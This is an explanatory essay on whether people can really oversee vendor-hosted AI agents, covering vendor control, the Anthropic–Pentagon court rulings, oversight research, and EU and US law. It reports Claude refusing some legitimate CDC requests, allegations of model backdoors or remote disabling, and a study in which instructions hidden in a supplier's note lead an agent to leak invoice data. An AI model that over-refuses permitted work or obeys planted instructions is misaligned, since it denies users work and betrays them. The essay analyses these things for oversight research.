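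Suppose a filter for dangerous chemistry wrongly blocks the invoices from three laboratory suppliers. The agent makes the other 1,197 payments, and the manager may think the batch is complete unless the application clearly reports the three failures.

A vendor can also suspend a customer's account, which affects far more work. Google Cloud's 2025 standard terms gave a customer that broke its acceptable use rules 24 hours to correct the problem after Google asked it to. Google could suspend the service immediately in more urgent cases, such as a threat to other customers or a legal requirement. Anthropic's commercial terms from the same year let it suspend a customer that it reasonably believed was breaking its rules, and promised only reasonable efforts to give written notice. They also allowed suspension if one of Anthropic's suppliers cut off a service that Anthropic needed.

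In a vendor-hosted application, the vendor may hold the account with the model company. One customer's misuse could lead the model company to suspend that account, which would stop every customer's agent, including the finance manager's. The manager would have broken no rule but would have no direct contract with the model company under which to appeal.

### CrowdStrike's faulty file, July 2024

Software on a customer's own computers can also change without the customer's approval. The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, which runs a program called a sensor on each protected machine. Customers could install the newest version of the sensor or stay one or two versions behind, so that other customers would run into any faults first.

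Those settings did not cover "Rapid Response Content", small files that defined the suspicious behaviour the sensor looked for. CrowdStrike treated these files as data rather than as a new version of the program, so it sent them to customers regardless of how many versions behind they had chosen to stay. It made this exception because a customer who waits weeks for information about a new attack has no protection against it in the meantime.

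At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty file of this kind. The file made the sensor try to read a 21st item from a list of 20, and the resulting error crashed Windows. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking software had let the file through. Earlier files had worked because they never made the sensor read the 21st item.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed. Withdrawing the file did not repair them, and many had to be started in a recovery mode so that somebody could delete the file by hand. Even administrators who had deliberately kept every sensor two versions behind could have had to do this.

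In August 2024, CrowdStrike announced that customers could now control when and where they deployed Rapid Response Content, and that it would release these files in stages. Customers' earlier update settings had worked as designed, but they didn't cover these files because CrowdStrike didn't count them as updates. An AI vendor makes a similar decision when it offers a fixed version of a model but remains free to change the filters or the agent's instructions.

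### Claude on the Pentagon's systems

A customer can go further than CrowdStrike's customers did and run a model on systems that the vendor cannot reach. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, did this with Anthropic's Claude. Its dispute with Anthropic led to two court rulings on how much control a vendor keeps.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways. Live safeguards detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene. Users also agree to a policy that prohibits certain uses.

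Since March 2025, the department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Claude Gov's monitoring records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block a request or change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The department's usage policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not directly see how the department used the model.

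In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, because the CDC was using a general commercial model. Anthropic then worked with the government and other companies to make the model usable for the CDC's work. The court found no evidence in the record that the CDC considered the limits malicious or negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

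The court did not describe the requests that Claude refused. Claude may have refused them because Anthropic trains it not to help make biological weapons, and a public health agency may ask legitimate questions about similar subjects. Whatever the cause, the CDC had the authority to do the work but still needed the vendor's help before the model would do all of it.

In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. It refused for the last time on 26 February 2026. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes.

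Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain "backdoors". He also accused Anthropic of seeking an approval role in operational decisions. Michael later said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either restriction. If that account is right, an officer with full authority over an operation could also have needed the vendor's approval. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy.

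The memo also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop that use. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company did not object to the use.

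The government, rather than the vendor, abruptly switched Claude off. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately, and Claude was gone from the Treasury's systems by the end of the following week. The Department of War gave itself 180 days to remove it. A manager at one of the faster agencies would have lost the model because of a decision made far above the agency's IT department.

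### What the California court found

Anthropic challenged the designation under one of the statutes, section 3252, in federal court in California. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found it undisputed that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" its models once they were running on national security systems, and could not view the department's prompts.

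A deployed Claude model also does not change by itself. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software, so any change requires training a new model to replace it. The department and outside cloud companies test each new model before the department approves it. They give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic responds to the department's feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

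Most of this evidence came from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, so the company had an interest in it. But the government offered nothing to contradict the declaration and relied on its description of the tests in the government's own argument. By the time of the ruling, the government had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

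Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin concluded that this definition covers hidden attacks, not a company openly insisting on contract terms. Lin also found that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

The department did not dispute that it decides when to deploy a new version of the model, so Lin saw no emergency that could justify acting without notice. Lin acknowledged that many IT vendors could use an update to secretly add unwanted functions, but found no reason to suspect Anthropic of this more than any other supplier.

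In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the department in the appeals case, argued that this reasoning gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential AI vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. That concern is reasonable for anyone planning an operation, but it is mostly about the contract, because Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy on a deployed model.

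### What the D.C. Circuit decided

Congress assigned challenges under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September 2026, that court upheld Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

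The 2018 Act defines supply chain risk more broadly. It covers "any person" rather than an adversary, and it includes the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation to deny its function. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, by CCIA (2026), a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. On that reading, the company's motive is irrelevant, and a vendor that trains its model to refuse certain tasks, and says so publicly, can still be a supply chain risk.

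The D.C. Circuit majority noted that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. It also cited the dispute over the overseas operation, which left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority treated Claude's refusals as evidence that the vendor's choices could stop a government user's work, whereas the California court had treated the refusals at the CDC as an ordinary customer problem that Anthropic helped to solve.

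Anthropic argued that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". Bot Mutiny, citing the opinion, reports that the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot rely on systems that "remain trapped in amber". This argument depends only on the department eventually needing a newer model, not on Anthropic having access to one already in use.

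At the hearing in May, the two judges had also focused on how hard AI models are to predict. Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a good reason to test a model carefully but a weaker reason to exclude one company, since the government had conceded in California that other models have the same problem.

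The two courts also disagreed about whether the department had considered milder measures. Both statutes allow an exclusion only if "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Lin found no discussion of such measures in the department's records. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every major contractor. The majority also deferred considerably to the department on national security, so its ruling establishes that the department had enough support for its judgement, but not that Anthropic was likely to interfere.

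In the dissent, Henderson argued that the Act's other verbs, such as "sabotage", limit "manipulate" to deliberate subversion by deceptive means, so the Act would not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. Henderson also warned that any company that replaces Anthropic would also have to accept the department's terms or risk the same label.

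The dissent seems stronger on how far the majority's definition could extend. Every company that trains a model arranges how it will behave, and most train it to refuse something. If the vendor's motive is irrelevant, the definition could cover nearly all of these companies, and the department would decide which ones to exclude. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, makes the related criticism that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words described different threats.

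The rulings do not formally conflict. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, but held that they did not control a case under the 2018 Act. Anthropic won in California but is still excluded under the 2018 Act. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision, either before the same three judges or before the full court ("en banc"). Anthropic argues in its petition that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still undecided on 20 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026)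 predicted that day that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch.

### Control now and control over the next version

The California ruling is good evidence that a customer can end a vendor's direct control over a model already in use. The court found that Anthropic could not filter the department's requests, change its settings or shut the model down. But the finding covers only one company and one arrangement, in which the department reached Claude through other companies' platforms. The court did not examine whether those companies could interrupt the service.

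Isolation does not remove what the vendor has trained into the model. If Claude Gov wrongly refused a task during an operation, Anthropic could not correct the model remotely, for the same reason it could not disable the model. The department might get around the refusal by rewording the request or using another model. For a lasting correction, Anthropic would have to train a new version and the department would have to test and install it. The CDC, which used a commercial model that Anthropic could reach, was able to get help with the model's refusals without waiting for a new model to pass military tests.

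Anthropic decides how each future version of the model behaves, and the department decides whether to install it. Lin emphasised the department's power to veto any update. The D.C. Circuit's majority emphasised Anthropic's control over the model's behaviour, because a customer that keeps rejecting updates is left with an ageing model.

Lin's argument is more convincing about sabotage, because a vendor sabotaging a new version would have to get it past the department's tests without knowing exactly when, or whether, the department would install it. On dependence, the majority is more convincing. AI models improve so quickly that a department which stayed with its 2025 version would soon be using a much weaker tool than its rivals. Changing suppliers would not end that dependence, because the new supplier would also train each version. At most, the department would get contract terms it preferred.

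The veto also helps only if the tests catch the problem. Testers who use prompts that resemble the department's usual work could miss a refusal that only an unusual request would trigger. If they did find such a refusal, they could reject the new version and keep the old one, but they would still have to ask Anthropic to train another.

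## Does an approval count as human oversight if the approver cannot intervene?

Suppose an auditor asks whether a person oversaw the payment run. The company can produce the finance manager's recorded approval of all 1,200 payments. But the approval screen listed only suppliers' names and amounts, so the manager could not see that some bank accounts were wrong. Once the batch was running, the manager could not stop it without an administrator or the vendor.

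### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), a team of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists, propose a test for such cases in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They start from the view that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that a person can do this effectively only with enough power over the outcome, enough knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

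The power condition, called causal power, means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only watch does not meet it, nor does someone who has only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The finance manager has causal power until approval, because refusing would keep all the money in the company's account. After that, the manager's power depends on what the vendor provides. A cancel button that confirms the request but does not stop the payments would be a pseudo-option.

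Knowledge, or epistemic access, means understanding the risk and knowing which action would reduce it. The manager lacked this knowledge at the approval screen, when a refusal would have prevented all 300 wrong payments. By the time someone noticed the wrong accounts and the manager decided to act, the agent had already sent 150 of the payments, so the manager had much less power to prevent the harm.

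Self-control covers attention as well as free choice. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, which is so uneventful that a person's mind would normally wander. Reading 1,200 nearly identical lines is a similar task. An approver's intentions can also conflict with the role. If the company judges its finance manager on how promptly suppliers are paid, the manager has a reason to approve a doubtful batch. Having to write a report after every refusal could have the same effect, although accountability can also make people more careful.

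Sterz and colleagues argue that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. On that view, the manager is not responsible for failing to stop payments that nobody in the manager's position could have stopped. The manager could still be responsible for agreeing to use a system with no way to stop payments, or for approving a list that omitted the bank details.

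Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so the test does not give a yes-or-no answer for every case. They deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" open because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. The test is most useful for finding what is missing. For example, training might make the finance manager more attentive, but the screen would still lack a bank account number and the vendor's software would still lack a stop button.

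### How an oversight rule can legitimise a flawed system

Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Green reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Many of them allow a government to use a risky algorithm if a person oversees its decisions. Green objects that most research suggests people cannot do this reliably. They tend to defer to automated advice even after training, and when they override it, they often make the decision worse. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

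If the oversight does not work, requiring it gives officials and the public a false sense of security and shifts blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it. Green describes the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The three companies behind the technology blamed the operators, and the police chief blamed a poor investigation. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they decided to put such a system into use.

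A vendor of payment agents could benefit from advertising that "a human approves every payment". The customer could repeat the claim to its auditors, even though neither company had checked whether the human can detect or stop a wrong payment.

Green's evidence is mostly about advice, such as risk scores for judges, who can reject a score but may use that power badly. The argument is even stronger for vendor-hosted agents, because the better training or explanations that can help a judge cannot give an approver the ability to intervene.

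The claim that people defer to machines needs some qualification. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, reports that the first randomised field trial of a decision aid, covering 1,891 cases, found no effect on the main outcomes. The review treats this as some reassurance that judges do not simply follow the software, but the result also gives some reason to doubt that the aid improves decisions. Sterz and colleagues also cite studies in which operators caught automated errors, and they warn against dismissing human oversight altogether.

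Green would also keep human judgement. He proposes that an agency justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public review this justification before the agency adopts the algorithm. A private company does not face this public review, but it could ask its vendor for the same evidence before signing a contract.

### Refusal as a form of control

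There is a good case that an approval counts as oversight even if the approver cannot intervene later, because refusing an action beforehand is a real power. For an irreversible action such as a FedNow payment, it may be the only power that matters. Sterz and colleagues accept a version of this argument. For a tool that recommends which applicants a university should admit, they suggest it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the recommendation and report problems to the supplier.

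The reply works well for a single payment if the screen shows the recipient, account and amount, and none of these can change before the money moves. It is weaker for the batch of 1,200. The manager can refuse the whole batch, which would also hold back 900 correct payments, but may be unable to refuse only the 300 wrong ones.

For many standing approvals, a manager's power to refuse the approval does not replace the ability to intervene later. Suppose that in January a manager agrees to let an agent make all payments below $5,000 for a year, and that 1,000 of each month's 1,200 payments qualify. That one decision covers 12,000 payments, most of them for invoices that do not exist yet. The manager could have refused the arrangement, but that is different from being able to refuse a particular payment in June. To prevent the June payment, the manager has to withdraw the approval or halt the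 agent in time.

Standing approvals are still hard to avoid. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer and more complex tasks. It recommends matching human review to the risk, and relaxing it only as an agent demonstrates reliability. It also makes developers responsible for building mechanisms that make an agent pause for a person. Under that approach, the finance manager might give a standing approval for payments to accounts the company has paid before, and review every payment to a new account. The manager would then have had to review each of the 300 wrong payments individually.

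Refusing can also take much more work than approving. If the manager rejects the batch, accounts staff who enter 40 payments an hour will need 30 hours to pay all 1,200 suppliers by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort.

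In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people have few options to choose from. They had 274 participants watch a simulated delivery drone in ten critical situations and choose among six actions within seven seconds. For some participants, support software disabled all but four, two or one of the actions. The software left the correct action available in the first nine situations, but in the last one every action led to a crash.

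Participants with only one available action made better decisions but felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six actions, who did not differ significantly from one another. All participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting did nothing to rescue the drone.

An approval screen with one proposed batch resembles the one-action version of this task. But refusal is a more meaningful choice for the finance manager, because refusing a payment usually only delays it, whereas refusing to steer a drone leaves it in danger. The experiment also measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were. The results suggest that a person who can only accept the software's proposal may stop feeling that the decision is their own.

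### Experiments with people who approve agents' actions

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared individual approvals with standing rules. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

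One group approved or denied every action and blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. This group blocked 53.9% of unrequested actions. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and blocked 39.6% (97 of 245).

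Most of the unrequested actions that went through were approved individually, not by standing approvals. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them one at a time. They approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they saw, though they could have refused each one. Rules of "allow" let through only another 15, while rules of "never" blocked 31.

Setting rules may have made participants feel safer and read the later requests less carefully. All three groups reported a high sense of control, including the one that blocked the least, which fits Green's worry about false security. But the comparison is limited because assignment was not fully random. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group with standing rules to even out the numbers. Unrequested actions were also not always harmful. All 31 people in the standing-rules group who saw a request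 to call the airport and confirm a flight approved it, and many travellers would welcome such a call.

Better information can help approvers refuse the right requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so an ordinary approval request gives no sign of a problem.

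Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers equally among four approval screens. Each person judged six legitimate requests and six that broke the user's instructions. The last column of the table applies the median decision time to the finance manager's batch.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Time for 1,200 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
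| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 5.4 hours |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 7.8 hours |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 12.9 hours |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 11.1 hours |

The fullest screens more than doubled the time per decision, and even with the best one, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Its adjusted advantage over the full log was 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range included zero. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which probably kept the volunteers alert, so a manager who sees one bad payment in a thousand may do worse.

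Hossain and colleagues also tested the software behind the best approval screen as an automatic gate that blocks actions without asking anyone. With one agent, the gate reduced the share of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%, though it interfered slightly with legitimate tasks. This test used different cases from the volunteers' test, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that customers should give automatic checks at least as much attention as the approval screen.

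More effort by the reviewer does not guarantee better oversight. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who checked code written by AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied greatly. Similarly, a finance manager could carefully check that 1,200 amounts add up to the right total, feel confident, and still miss every wrong account.

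Outside the laboratory, many people stop reviewing agents' actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users had switched on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the action would do. The reports were voluntary, so the figures do not show how often approvals fail in general.

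### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of these conditions legal requirements, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring and assessing a person's creditworthiness, so an agent that screens job applicants would normally be covered. The finance manager's agent probably would not be, because paying suppliers is not on the list.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider, here the vendor, can meet this duty by building oversight measures into the system where that is technically feasible, by identifying measures for the customer to carry out, or by doing both. The customer of a vendor-hosted service can appoint and train a reviewer, but the vendor has to build any stop button.

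The system must let the overseer understand its limits, interpret its output, and decide not to use it. It must also let the overseer "disregard, override or reverse the output" and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. On a plain reading, a hosted hiring agent with an approval screen but no way to interrupt it would not meet these requirements.

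The vendor has some room to disagree, because the Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues, who studied a nearly final version of the Act, conclude that not every system will need every measure and that courts will have to decide what effective oversight means in a particular case. The wording is also easier to apply to a score than to an action, because an employer can disregard an applicant's low score but cannot reverse a rejection email that the applicant has already read.

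The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the customer to monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the customer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the vendor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use of the system.

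The customer can easily suspend use if that means starting no new tasks. If a task is already running on the vendor's computers, the customer may have a legal duty to suspend it but no quick way to do so. The Act sets a similar limit on record-keeping, as the customer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only those "under their control".

None of these duties applies yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation cites delays in technical standards and national supervision. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

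If a vendor puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Vendors update hosted services constantly, so the rules will probably come to apply to many of them, but it may be hard to tell whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

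### Decisions about people: the GDPR, SCHUFA and platform work

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

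Adding a token reviewer does not exempt a decision from Article 22. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Green notes that some guidance also treats a decision as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. The agreement rate alone is a poor measure. If a system is wrong in 1% of cases and a reviewer overrides it in 10%, at least nine out of ten overrides replace a correct result.

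In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about a credit score supplied by a third party. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt and sells the score to banks and other businesses. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA to explain her score and delete some of her data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that its customers made the decisions.

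The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led a bank to refuse a loan. If only the bank's final decision counted, SCHUFA could avoid Article 22, and the bank would often be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

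The ruling matters for vendor-hosted services because a score can count as the decision even if a person formally makes it, as when a bank employee clicks "refuse" whenever the score is low. Metropolitan, the property manager that told Mary Louis it could not override SafeRent's result, relied on a score in much the same way, although her case arose under American law. The court did not say exactly how much reliance counts as "strongly". Article 22 also protects individuals, so a company could not use it to challenge a misdirected supplier payment.

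The EU's Platform Work Directive is more explicit about the power to override. It covers companies that organise work through an app, such as ride-hailing and delivery services. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

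The directive also protects overseers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this job. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends similar protection for oversight in general, so that employees who are measured on how many cases they complete do not harm their careers by overriding a system. This addresses the conflict of intentions that Sterz and colleagues describe. An employee who can override the system but loses a bonus for slowing the queue has less power than the job description suggests. But a platform that rents its software could give its staff full authority and protection and still have to ask the vendor to restore a worker's account.

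### Brokers' control of their own risk checks

US securities law instead requires a firm to control the automatic checks themselves. A broker with market access can send orders directly to a stock exchange, for itself or its clients. Computers send these orders far too quickly for a person to approve each one. In 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which requires these brokers to apply limits and checks before orders reach the market.

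The checks must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. They must also restrict the system to authorised people and ensure that staff monitoring trading receive immediate reports of completed trades. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires the checks to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions that allow the broker to share some of them.

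Brokers may still use risk tools from independent vendors if they keep exclusive control of them and investigate how they work rather than relying only on the vendor's assurances, according to SEC staff guidance reported by the National Law Review. A broker may pass control of particular regulatory checks to a client only if the client is also a broker, is better placed to apply them and is not trading for its own account.

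Some firms have failed to meet this standard. *Market Access Rule*, from the industry's self-regulatory body, FINRA, lists brokers that used vendors' tools without understanding how they worked. Others let an exchange or private trading venue set the financial limits on their orders without their involvement. FINRA had already said in 2017 that firms using outside tools "remain responsible for compliance", according to Mondaq's *SEC And FINRA Signal Renewed Focus On Vendor Management*.

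The rule therefore allows a vendor to write the software, provided that the broker decides what the software blocks. If a similar rule covered supplier payments, the finance manager's company could use the vendor's payment limits only if it could set and change them itself. A limit that only the vendor could adjust would not qualify, even if a manager approved every batch.

The AI Act focuses on what a person can understand and do, and would apply to many kinds of high-risk decisions. The market access rule is much narrower, but it protects against errors that happen before anyone has time to react. It suits limits that a computer can check, such as the size of an order. It would work less well for deciding whether to reject a job applicant, where no simple limit separates a good decision from a bad one.

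### Knight Capital, August 2012

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US stock broker, lost a lot of money within minutes while using new software for sending orders to the market. A technician had failed to install the software on one of eight servers, so that server ran an old function that Knight had stopped using years earlier. The function kept sending orders without detecting that the original ones had already been filled.

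In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million. The SEC fined it $12 million the following year for violating the market access rule.

Knight ran its own system, so it did not have to ask a vendor for help. Its engineers had the authority and access to turn the servers off. But they did not know what was wrong, and in one attempt to fix the problem they made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which allowed the old function to run on those too.

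Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails that referred to the error, but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight's tool for monitoring its trading positions relied on people to notice a problem. An automatic limit linked to the orders could have stopped them before anyone worked out the cause.

Knight's engineers could intervene because the firm owned the system, but they did not know enough to do so effectively in time. If the same fault occurred in a vendor-hosted service and lost $10 million a minute, the customer would lose that much for every minute it spent waiting to reach the vendor's support staff.

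## Who is answerable for an action the approver could not stop?

Suppose the finance manager's payments averaged $2,000 each. The agent sent 180 of them, worth $360,000, to the wrong account, and the company later recovered 105 of those payments. It has lost the remaining $150,000 and still has to pay the 180 suppliers, because paying a stranger does not normally settle a debt.

The company now has to decide whether to discipline anyone, for example with a warning, a lost bonus or dismissal. If the suppliers remain unpaid, they can sue, and a court will decide who is liable to them. The company and the vendor may also disagree about who bears the $150,000, which depends mostly on their contract. The answers to these questions can differ. A company can owe a supplier money even if no employee did anything wrong, and a vendor can be at fault without owing its customer anything.

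### Blaming the person who approved

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how the person nearest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

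One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light suggested the valve was closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators misjudged the situation, and much of the blame fell on them. A finance manager could make the same mistake if the screen showed "cancelled" when the payment tool had only acknowledged the request to cancel.

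The timing of the payment run gives a rough idea of how much blame the manager deserves. The agent sent 90 of the 180 wrong payments before anyone noticed, 60 while the manager was deciding, and 30 while the stop took effect. A faster decision could have prevented at most 60. The first 90 depended on how the company monitored the run, and the last 30 on the vendor's software. The manager took two minutes, which was a reasonable time to decide whether to halt 840 payments, 630 of which were correct.

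Elish's description would fit well if the company dismissed the manager for the whole loss, because the approval screen did not show the bank accounts. It would fit badly if the screen had warned that bank details had changed and the manager had approved the batch without reading the warning.

Limited control does not always excuse the person nearest to the system. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and criticised Uber's safety practices. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Although the outcome looks like a moral crumple zone, the driver had a working brake and was responsible for watching the road. A finance manager who cannot stop an automated action has a stronger excuse.

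Elish's argument is based on a few well-known accidents, so it shows how blame can shift towards an operator but not how often it does. Nobody appears to have counted how often companies discipline managers for approving an agent's mistakes.

In some industries, a regulator can also punish the manager. Reed and colleagues explain that senior managers at UK financial firms are personally responsible for achieving the outcomes that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires, and can face penalties for breaking its conduct rules. The FCA's earlier publications suggested that it would be unlikely to accept an AI system's autonomy as a defence. Its 2026 Mills Review, on AI in retail financial services, left the matter to future reform.

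### The case for holding the customer responsible

However, there is a good argument for holding the company answerable. It chose the vendor, accepted the vendor's terms, gave the agent access to company money and saved on wages. The manager could have refused the batch. The unpaid suppliers had no say in any of this, so it would be unfair to make them wait while the company and its vendor argue about whose software failed.

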